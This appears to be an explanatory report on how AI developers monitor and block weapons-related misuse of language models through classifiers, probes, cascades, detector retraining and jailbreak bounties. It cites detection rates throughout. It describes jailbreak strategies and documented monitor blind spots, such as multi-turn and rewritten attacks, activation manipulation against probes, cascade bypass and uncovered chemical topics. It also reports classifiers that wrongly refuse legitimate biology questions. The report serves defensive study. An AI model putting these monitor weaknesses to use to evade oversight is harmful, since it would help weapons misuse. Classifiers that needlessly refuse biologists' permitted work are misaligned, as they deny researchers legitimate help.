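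Anthropic interpreted "robust" in the ASL-3 standard, which does not define the term numerically, to mean that it must identify the most likely ways a model could help someone obtain and use a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It counted only the harm that AI adds to what an attacker could have done with the tools of 2023. Anthropic acknowledged that the standard could be read more strictly, as requiring it to guard against every path or stop every attempt. It rejected that reading partly because its policy also requires monitoring and quick repairs, which would make little sense if the defences were never supposed to fail.

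The main obstacle is the set of real-time classifiers trained on written rules. Anthropic tested whether they covered enough of biology by giving them questions from two published tests. They blocked the question or the answer in 64.6% of cases from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and in 72.3% from the Virology Capabilities Test. The creators of both tests had left out the most dangerous material, and Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to block everything, so the remainder is not a miss rate. The classifiers blocked 100% of queries from Anthropic's own trial of planning an attack.

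The new classifiers also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 examples that Anthropic made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. They blocked 98.3% of successful attacks from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. These results favour the new classifiers, but both tests used old attacks. Anthropic warned that the deployed classifiers were smaller than those in its human tests and had a lower target for false positives, so they might be less robust than those tests suggested.

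Offline monitoring looks for jailbreaks that got past the guards. How well it works is normally hard to measure, because nobody knows how many attackers it has missed. Anthropic planned to run the monitors on traffic from its bounty participants. The company knows these people are trying to break the safeguards, so it can check how many of them the monitors identify.

Anthropic also pays threat-intelligence firms to watch public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks and stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. Keys from organisations exempt from the blocking classifiers are a particular concern, because anyone who stole one could use the model without those classifiers. Anthropic can turn the classifiers back on for any of these vetted customers if it finds signs of misuse.

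Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations of it and train a new classifier on them. The company tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack sessions, split by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one or two hours, though deploying it could take days.

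The repair raised the filter's false-positive rate on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic believed it could undo this by adding more examples of harmless advanced biology. Without such a correction, each repair could make the filter a little stricter for biologists.

### The argument from time and cost

In arguing that these measures suffice, Anthropic first considered a beginner who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The simplest way to get them would be to find a universal jailbreak on the internet. Anthropic argued that such jailbreaks would rarely be available for Opus 4, because they are hard to find and the company can fix them soon after learning of them.

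The February 2025 demonstration supports the claim that they are hard to find. Each of the four participants or teams who passed all eight levels needed at least 33 hours by Anthropic's estimate, and the average was 50. An approach that had worked on seven questions did not immediately work on the eighth, which took at least three more hours. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader.

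Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make answers worse. In the demonstration, successful answers generally contained fewer technical details than answers from an unguarded model. On the sixth question they averaged 6.0, while the unguarded model scored 9.6. Anthropic calls the unguarded model's scores "consistently much higher", but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better, 4.8 against 4.4. Participants also moved on as soon as they passed a level, so their scores don't show how much detail more work could have produced. Anthropic acknowledges this and relies in part on a separate internal study in which a jailbreak also reduced the model's usefulness.

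Anthropic forecast that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. At that rate, an attacker would have 6 to 12 days of access during a 60-day project, enough to ask dozens of questions. The attacker would still have to notice each jailbreak before Anthropic fixed it, and would have no help if an experiment failed on any of the other days. The argument is therefore strong only if beginners need advice throughout the work and can't collect most of it in advance.

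Someone could also find a jailbreak and keep it secret. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because the attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists who were also looking. A jailbreak sold on the black market would stay secret only if no buyer reported it, even for the reward. Anthropic also thought theft of the model itself was unlikely.

Anthropic also considered the possibility that the output classifiers would stop running while the model kept answering harmful questions. It judged this somewhat worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available, but expected it to be rare.

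### June and July: OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor

In June 2025, OpenAI said it was running monitors for suspicious biological activity across all products that used its most advanced models. It had tried early versions on o3 and other models below the High threshold, and used the experience to improve the software and its human review. It expected upcoming models to reach that threshold.

OpenAI released the first model it treated that way, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July. The model can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives a public summary of OpenAI's Safeguards Report and describes a two-stage monitor.

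A fast classifier first checks whether the text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model determines where the content falls in OpenAI's classification of biological threats and whether the user may see it. This limits the cost, because the slower model runs only on conversations the classifier passes on. The system checks all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final output.

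OpenAI's classification has three main categories. "Biological weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. "High risk dual use biology" covers practical help with designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even when the purpose is a vaccine. "Low risk dual use biology" covers general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work. The reasoning monitor is meant to catch cases where the AI agent's training on these categories fails.

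| Part of the monitor | What it decides | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Whether text is about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Whether biology content gives weapons help or high-risk dual-use help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Low precision is a small problem for the topic classifier. If it mistakes a cooking question for biology, the reasoning monitor can still let the answer through, and OpenAI loses only some computation. Missing a biology question is worse, because the reasoning monitor then never checks it. OpenAI therefore chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of biology content, which it measured using synthetic labels on text representative of its real traffic.

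OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on much harder material, which biology experts had labelled by hand. The test included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. The monitor's recall was 83.8%, meaning it missed about one in six dangerous examples in a set chosen to be difficult. OpenAI had reported 98.7% in April, but on a different set, so the lower figure does not mean that the monitor had become worse.

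If both results carried over to real weapons requests, and the two parts made their mistakes independently, the system would catch about 80% of those requests. The true figure could be higher, because many real requests would be easier to recognise than the test examples, or lower for an attacker who kept trying new disguises.

Precision is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI did not publish the share of test examples that were harmful. If half were harmful, the reported figures imply that the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless examples. If a fifth were harmful, it wrongly flagged about 11%. Neither number would apply to ordinary biology questions, because the test consisted of difficult cases. OpenAI said it had prioritized recall and that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses.

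OpenAI's High threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, but the topic classifier described in the card selects for biology. A question about a nerve agent would apparently not reach the reasoning monitor through this classifier, so stopping it would depend on the AI agent's refusals or other checks.

### What testers found in ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had 16 people with relevant PhDs attack the agent before release. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed each problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. The testers also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed too cautious about safe questions.

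The most successful attacks came from the UK AI Security Institute. Over four rounds of testing, it found seven universal attacks, first on o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, and they also worked on early versions of the agent. Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute could read the monitors' reasoning and the text of the rules they applied, because OpenAI gave it access. OpenAI patched all seven attacks, but when it published the card, it had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing.

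FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and got past some layers of its safeguards but never all of them. It found the agent more resistant than comparable models. It also warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

To check whether novices could still learn something dangerous, OpenAI gave people without a biology background hour-long quizzes about making either the plant toxin abrin or anthrax. Average scores on abrin were 44.7% with ordinary internet search and 50.5% with the agent. On anthrax they were 37.8% with search and 36.9% with the agent. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large benefit and found none, which does not rule out a smaller one. An hour-long quiz is also a weak test of OpenAI's own threat model, which involves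 weeks of questions.

OpenAI also tested its account enforcement by sending two days of the testers' traffic to the teams that review users. Every active tester ended up in the queue for high-risk cases, and staff banned the accounts. This checked that the process worked from start to finish, but the testers were making many obviously suspicious requests, so it gives little idea of whether reviewers would notice someone who asked one careful question a week.

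OpenAI listed several remaining risks. A user might combine harmless answers from different sessions, or briefly see forbidden content in a summary of the agent's reasoning before the monitor blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought this content would rarely be detailed enough to cause harm.

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof of the danger, for publishing so much and for bringing in outside testers. She compared the three categories of biology to a traffic light and thought other developers should adopt the company's approach. But she asked how well this scheme would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it could detect and stop someone misusing the system. The card partly answers the first question. It reports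 no detection times, although OpenAI's safety case depends on catching a persistent user before weeks of questions lead to a weapon.

### August: the same monitors for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and treated its reasoning versions, gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini, as High in biology. It used the monitors it had built for ChatGPT agent and did not retest them separately. The GPT-5 system card repeats the July recall and precision figures. Reusing those figures is reasonable if dangerous answers from GPT-5 look much like those in the earlier test. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give a safe partial answer where older models would refuse, which may have produced more of the borderline replies that are hardest to classify.

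GPT-5 was also the first model with these safeguards that OpenAI offered through its API, which outside developers use to build their own products. A suspicious question might then come from someone OpenAI knows only through the developer, so the company added a way for developers to identify their users. OpenAI can also hold back an answer until the monitor has finished checking it. When a customer's contract forbids OpenAI to store exchanges, the company still screens them in real time but has no stored replies to analyze later.

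The new tests covered the model and the safeguards together. Nineteen people with PhDs in biology spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 through the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained information specific enough to be practically useful for a weapon, and said its monitor would have blocked them.

Participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI models, made 28,367 attempts, of which 277 (0.98%) produced jailbreak reports that OpenAI considered high quality. OpenAI sorted these reports into six groups and examined ten from each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two were not really harmful. As in April, this result covers only finished attacks, and the attackers did not get to respond to being blocked. The contest did provide some evidence about live use, since the system blocked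 people trying to jailbreak it about once every four messages.

FAR.AI spent another 80 hours on GPT-5. The only possible way it found past the whole monitoring system produced much worse answers.

### What the providers disclosed

By August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published enough to compare the outlines of their monitoring, but they had measured different things.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT agent and GPT-5) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) |
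|---|---|---|
| Focus of the monitors | Biology | Biological weapons at first |
| Stated coverage | All traffic of the agent and the GPT-5 reasoning models | The same real-time guards on Anthropic's and partners' systems |
| Main detection result | 83.8% recall on hard examples | 99.7% of known jailbreak variants blocked |
| Evidence on wrong blocks | 64.7% precision on hard examples | 21.5% of a set of hard biology questions blocked, after a test repair |

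The 83.8% and 99.7% figures come from different tests, so they don't show that Anthropic's system is better. OpenAI deliberately collected attacks that had fooled its monitor, while Anthropic applied known methods to 25 questions and counted a success if its classifiers blocked either the question or the answer. A fair comparison would require running both systems on the same attacks and the same harmless questions.

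xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, names malicious use as one of two main categories of risk and commits the company to evaluating its models and adding safeguards. A general commitment of this kind can't be set beside a recall figure or a statement of coverage. The detail in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports is also no evidence that Google or Meta lacked monitoring. Google serves its Gemini models itself and can check their traffic in the same way. Meta had released its Llama models for people to download, and a provider cannot monitor questions that someone asks of a copy on their own computer. Anthropic's policy notes that a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are public may be unable to pass the ASL-3 attack tests at all, because users can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

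Outsiders could check some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims by attacking the models, as the UK institute and FAR.AI did. They could not check the recall and precision of OpenAI's monitors without its labelled examples, or confirm that the monitors ran on 100% of traffic without access to its systems. Anthropic's 99.7% figure and its tests of rapid repair also depended on private data. Both companies kept their full safeguards reports internal, so only they could compare the published summaries with the evidence they had used to approve the releases.

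## Late 2025 and early 2026: checking every exchange at lower cost

A provider pays to monitor every exchange, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking all traffic with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of serving it. A smaller monitor costs less, but even the small classifiers in Anthropic's first system added almost a quarter to the computation needed to run Claude.

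Anthropic published a redesign in January 2026. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared their version of the older design with three successors, measuring how much computation each one used, how much ordinary traffic it refused and how often human attackers got past it.

### Reading the question and the reply together

In the older design, one classifier read the question and another read only the reply. Further testing revealed attacks that exploited this split. Some requests became recognisable as harmful only once the model had begun to answer them, and some replies looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the question. The attacks usually made the model's answers worse. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers worried that people would find attacks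 that weakened the answers even less.

The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the question first and then scores the reply together with the question, in batches of tokens, as the model writes it. It needed no special training because the existing question classifier worked well when it was also given the replies.

To compare the designs, Anthropic had people try to get past each one with eight questions about CBRN weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Attackers found 13 against the older design in 695,000 queries and two against the exchange classifier in 226,000, about half as many per query.

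The exchange classifier's rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the classifier had been no better than the older design, 226,000 queries would have produced about four on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The time attackers needed is further evidence that it was better. Attackers found four jailbreaks of the older design that worked on all eight questions, which by their own reports took an average of 27 hours each. They found only one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

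The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older design, because a larger model now had to read the replies.

### A cheap check first

Anthropic reduced the compute needed with a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. OpenAI's biology monitor already had two stages, but its first stage flagged exchanges by topic, while Anthropic's flags signs of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the second check to referring a request to a manager instead of turning it down.

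Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, give the formula for the average cost:

average cost = cost of first check + (share passed on × cost of second check)

In the invented example below, answering an exchange costs 100 units, and so does checking it with a monitor as large as the model.

| Invented example | First check | Share passed on | Second check | Average cost of monitoring |
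|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large monitor on everything | none | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Small classifier, then large monitor | 5 | 4% | 100 | 9 |
| Almost free check, then large monitor | 0.1 | 4% | 100 | 4.1 |

The small classifier cuts the cost of monitoring from 100 units to 9. More than half of the remaining cost comes from the small classifier itself, because it checks every exchange. Making this first check almost free removes most of that expense. After that, the provider can save more only by sending fewer exchanges to the second check or by making that check cheaper.

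Anthropic's cascade had the same problem as the second row, with the first classifier accounting for about 77% of the total cost. That classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from a newer model and more efficient software, which alone made the second classifier three times cheaper.

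Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a cascade also lets attackers avoid the strong classifier entirely if they can get a request past the weak first one. Anthropic therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier tests. Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

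### Probes

When a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each layer, and uses them to choose its next word. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The model has already computed them, so the probe adds almost no computation.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For a token with activations *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the score is

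*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

where the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. The function 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns this score into a probability between 0 and 1, and the probe flags the text if the probability is above the threshold. Suppose a model had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 1.2, 0.4 and −2 and a constant of −0.5. The score would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a probability of about 0.62. With a threshold of 0.9, the probe would let the text through.

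Real probes use many thousands of activations but are still tiny. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The probe is hard to train because, like the 2025 reply classifier, it scores every token but learns from one label for the whole exchange, and most harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If half the exchanges with a certain opening turn out to be harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe to score that opening at 50%, even though the opening itself is harmless.

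To deal with this, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd word could not trigger a flag. They also weighted the penalty for a wrong score at each token in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the averaged score. Tokens the probe considers harmless then count for very little, so the probe can give an innocent opening a low score even when the exchange later becomes harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large penalty, which suits a system where one flag stops the reply. This worked better than the 2025 method, which trained the classifier on the highest score so far.

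Anthropic tested a probe of this kind on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information. The probe used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and missed about 1.4% of the harmful answers. That was nearly as good as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe used alone would have flagged more harmless scientific requests, including those from biologists and chemists.

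The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores caught more attacks than either did alone. Two separate classifiers made more similar mistakes, and combining them helped less.

Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its activations. That is plausible for someone with access only to a chat window. But *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which attackers who knew about such a detector changed the activations enough to evade it.

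### The combined system

In Anthropic's final design, a probe checks every exchange as Claude writes the reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange. The system then bases its decision on the two scores combined, with the probe's weighted 55% and the classifier's 45%.

Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the system scored live traffic but its flags did not affect users. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000.

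| Anthropic's system | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

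The clearest result is that the final system needs only about a fortieth of the computation the exchange classifier does. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. At that price, a provider has little financial reason to leave any traffic unchecked.

Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals overstates the improvement. It compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the first system in 2025, which came from a small sample of conversations. Anthropic's own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The exchange classifier and the first cascade both refused less traffic than the final system.

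Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, though a flag rate on live traffic also counts any real weapons requests that were flagged. Such requests are so rare that the flag rate and the rate of wrongful refusals should be nearly identical.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is the lowest rate of the four systems, but the final system also faced the fewest queries, and the older design's rate would have produced only three or four vulnerabilities over that many. Anthropic also replaced half the questions, raised the top reward and gave attackers sample questions with grading rubrics before it tested the last two systems. The test supports the claim that the final system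 is about as robust as the more expensive ones, but it is too small to show how much better it is.

The researchers add that, as in the 2024 contest, faults in the surrounding software created effective jailbreaks during development.

### Google's probes and unfamiliar inputs

Google DeepMind published its work on probes in the same month. Working with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues studied requests for help with cyberattacks rather than weapons, but they expect many of their findings to carry over. False alarms are hard to avoid when detecting cyber misuse, because attackers' questions look much like those of people who defend computer systems, and somewhat like ordinary programming questions.

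Their main concern was what happens when real inputs differ from the training data. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short single prompts, using activations from one middle layer of the model. They then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks and prompts padded with computer code. The harmless padded prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

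The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. On very long prompts it missed 99% of attacks, because a few suspicious words barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The researchers' preferred probe calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so a short harmful passage produces a high score however much harmless text surrounds it.

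| Error | Simple averaging probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
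| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by a model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe did well on long prompts although its training included none. A probe trained directly on long prompts performed slightly better overall, but training it cost 22 times as much. The preferred probe still had serious weaknesses. It missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns and more than 40% of those that Gemini had rewritten as stories. All the rewritten attacks in the test had produced a harmful answer, so the rewriting had not simply made them harmless.

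A false-positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary prompts is also too high for blocking, because it would interrupt 70,000 of every ten million exchanges. Google's solution is again a cascade, this time with two thresholds. The probe dismisses prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies those in between. In the tests, this combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide and overlapped.

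Kramár and colleagues report that their findings shaped the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The probes in the study read only what the user sends, so they can't catch a harmless-looking question that leads to a harmful answer, the gap Anthropic's exchange classifier was meant to close. The researchers also say their methods do little against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

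### How detectors age

Inputs can also drift from the training data over time. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Retraining the detector every week solved most of the problem. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts itself, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels. With the false-positive rate held at 0.1%, this caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector. Retraining on human labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own labels.

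Self-labelling works only while jailbreaks change slowly. The detector must already recognise most new jailbreaks, because it labels any it misses as harmless and then trains on them. When the researchers started with one week of labelled data instead of a month and retrained monthly, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false-positive rate, almost the same share as it caught without retraining.

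For jailbreaks unlike any in the training data, Piet and colleagues built a second method, which they call active monitoring. It tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded:

1. It selects exchanges in which the model gave a harmful reply.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the question it came with.
3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model.
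4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system records a jailbreak.

At a 1% false-positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output. Its rate for all jailbreak attempts was lower, at 81.5%, because it ignores those that fail. The retrained detector had higher rates on both measures, but it did worse on two automated attack methods that were absent from the data. Among attacks that produced harmful output, active monitoring caught 79% of one type and 51% of the other, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%.

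A 1% false-positive rate is too high for automatic blocking, so the researchers suggest using active monitoring to alert analysts to new jailbreaks. That would suit Anthropic's rapid repairs, which can begin only after someone has found the jailbreak. Applying the method to weapons would take more work, because the first step depends on recognising a harmful reply, and the study did this with OpenAI's general moderation filter, which was not built to recognise weapons research.

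The dataset also makes the problem look easier than it is. Most of the jailbreak prompts are variations on 76 templates from a public website, which the researchers sampled by user votes. They all work in a single message, and nobody wrote them to evade this detector. If someone kept a new method private, the detector would have no gradual change to learn from.

### Good averages and bad thresholds

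Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all traffic, but a provider can use only thresholds that flag very little of it.

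An invented example shows how misleading a high AUROC can be. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 attacks, and every attack scores higher than 920 of the harmless prompts but lower than the other 80. The AUROC is 0.92. The provider can tolerate flagging only 5% of harmless prompts, so it sets the threshold to flag the 50 with the highest scores. All 100 attacks score below that threshold, so the detector catches none of them.

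Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, including a linear probe, on four small open models and twelve families of jailbreaks. On one model, a detector had an AUROC of 0.918 against one family but caught only 0.2% of that family's attacks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. On another model, the same detector caught 11% of those attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

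The detectors caught fewer attacks at stricter thresholds. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.962, caught 17.4%.

The results also depended on which harmless prompts the researchers used to set the threshold. They first used 200 instructions written for the purpose, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. At that threshold, the linear probe flagged between 12% and 20% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts reduced the false alarms, but on one model it also cut the share of attacks the probe caught from 95% to 71%.

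These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the probe used a single layer and 1,600 training examples, so the percentages don't carry over to Claude or Gemini. Anthropic and Google had also partly accounted for the problem. Anthropic set the thresholds for its main comparisons to flag 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations, and Google gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

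Tehabsim and colleagues also tried to repair the detector that had missed nearly all of one jailbreak family. The detector compares each prompt with harmful and harmless examples, so they replaced 200 of its 800 harmful examples with ones resembling the missed attacks. On one model, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. On another model, the same change reduced detection of that family and cut the average for the others from 47% to about 10%. A provider that patches its detector against a new jailbreak therefore has to retest it on the old ones.

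## May 2025 to November 2026: paying outsiders to find jailbreaks

A provider can patch its detectors only against jailbreaks it knows about. It can learn of more by paying bounties to outsiders who find a way past its safeguards and report it. Anthropic and OpenAI began with short contests, and by mid-2026 both ran bounty programmes that accepted reports all year.

Anthropic (2025) opened a bounty programme with HackerOne in May 2025. It invited people from its 2024 contest and took applications from others experienced in finding jailbreaks. Participants attacked unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could earn up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on CBRN topics. The company kept the programme invitation-only so it could respond to reports quickly. The programme ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4.

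### How a bounty works

OpenAI screened testers for its ChatGPT agent bounty in July 2025. It asked applicants for their affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan, and also invited people from a vetted list, according to its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). Everyone it admitted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets similar conditions. It also gives testers free access, for authorised attacks only, to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public model. An ordinary subscriber who sent the same questions would break the rules and could lose their account.

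The provider then gives the testers a set of forbidden questions. To win the top prize for ChatGPT agent, a tester needed one prompt that, starting from a new conversation, got answers to all ten questions on biology and chemistry. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the requirement that the prompt work "without prompting moderation", so a prompt that got all ten answers but set off OpenAI's moderation system would not win. This is closer to what a real attacker needs, because someone who keeps triggering flags may lose the account before finishing the work.

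Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy with an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale, up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. It could also make smaller awards for partial success. Anthropic's approach gives people more reason to keep looking after someone has won, which is useful because a second jailbreak may need a different fix.

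Testers have to keep almost everything secret. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to reveal the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely store, share or publish whatever they submit.

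After receiving a report, OpenAI reproduces the jailbreak, adds a countermeasure and tests again, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Anthropic can use a report in the rapid repair process it tested in 2025, and even failed attacks help it test its offline monitors.

### Larger rewards and fewer questions

| Programme | System under attack | Requirement for the top reward | Top reward |
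|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Universal jailbreak on CBRN topics | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One prompt for ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, terms of March 2026 | Classifiers on its most advanced public model | Universal jailbreak with detailed answers on biological threats | $35,000 |
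| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | One prompt for five biology questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreak of a set biology challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, an OpenAI application for programmers. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned that contest into an ongoing private programme with rolling applications and doubled the reward for both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July.

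Halving the number of questions also made the prize easier to win. If a prompt had an 80% chance of getting an adequate answer to each question, independently of the others, it would succeed on all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and on all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Real questions differ in difficulty, so the effect depends on which ones OpenAI dropped or replaced. But if the same people had tried equally hard, an unclaimed five-question prize would be somewhat better evidence of strong safeguards than an unclaimed ten-question prize.

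Both companies also narrowed the scope of their programmes. Anthropic's 2025 programme covered CBRN topics and OpenAI's first two covered biology and chemistry, but their 2026 terms cover only biology. A tester who found a way to get detailed instructions for a nerve agent would not clearly qualify for either company's top reward.

OpenAI opened a bounty to the general public in March 2026, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) said it would keep handling biological risks through private campaigns. The public programme does pay for reports of ways to evade account suspensions and bans. These reports could also matter for weapons monitoring, since a ban does little if the user can open another account.

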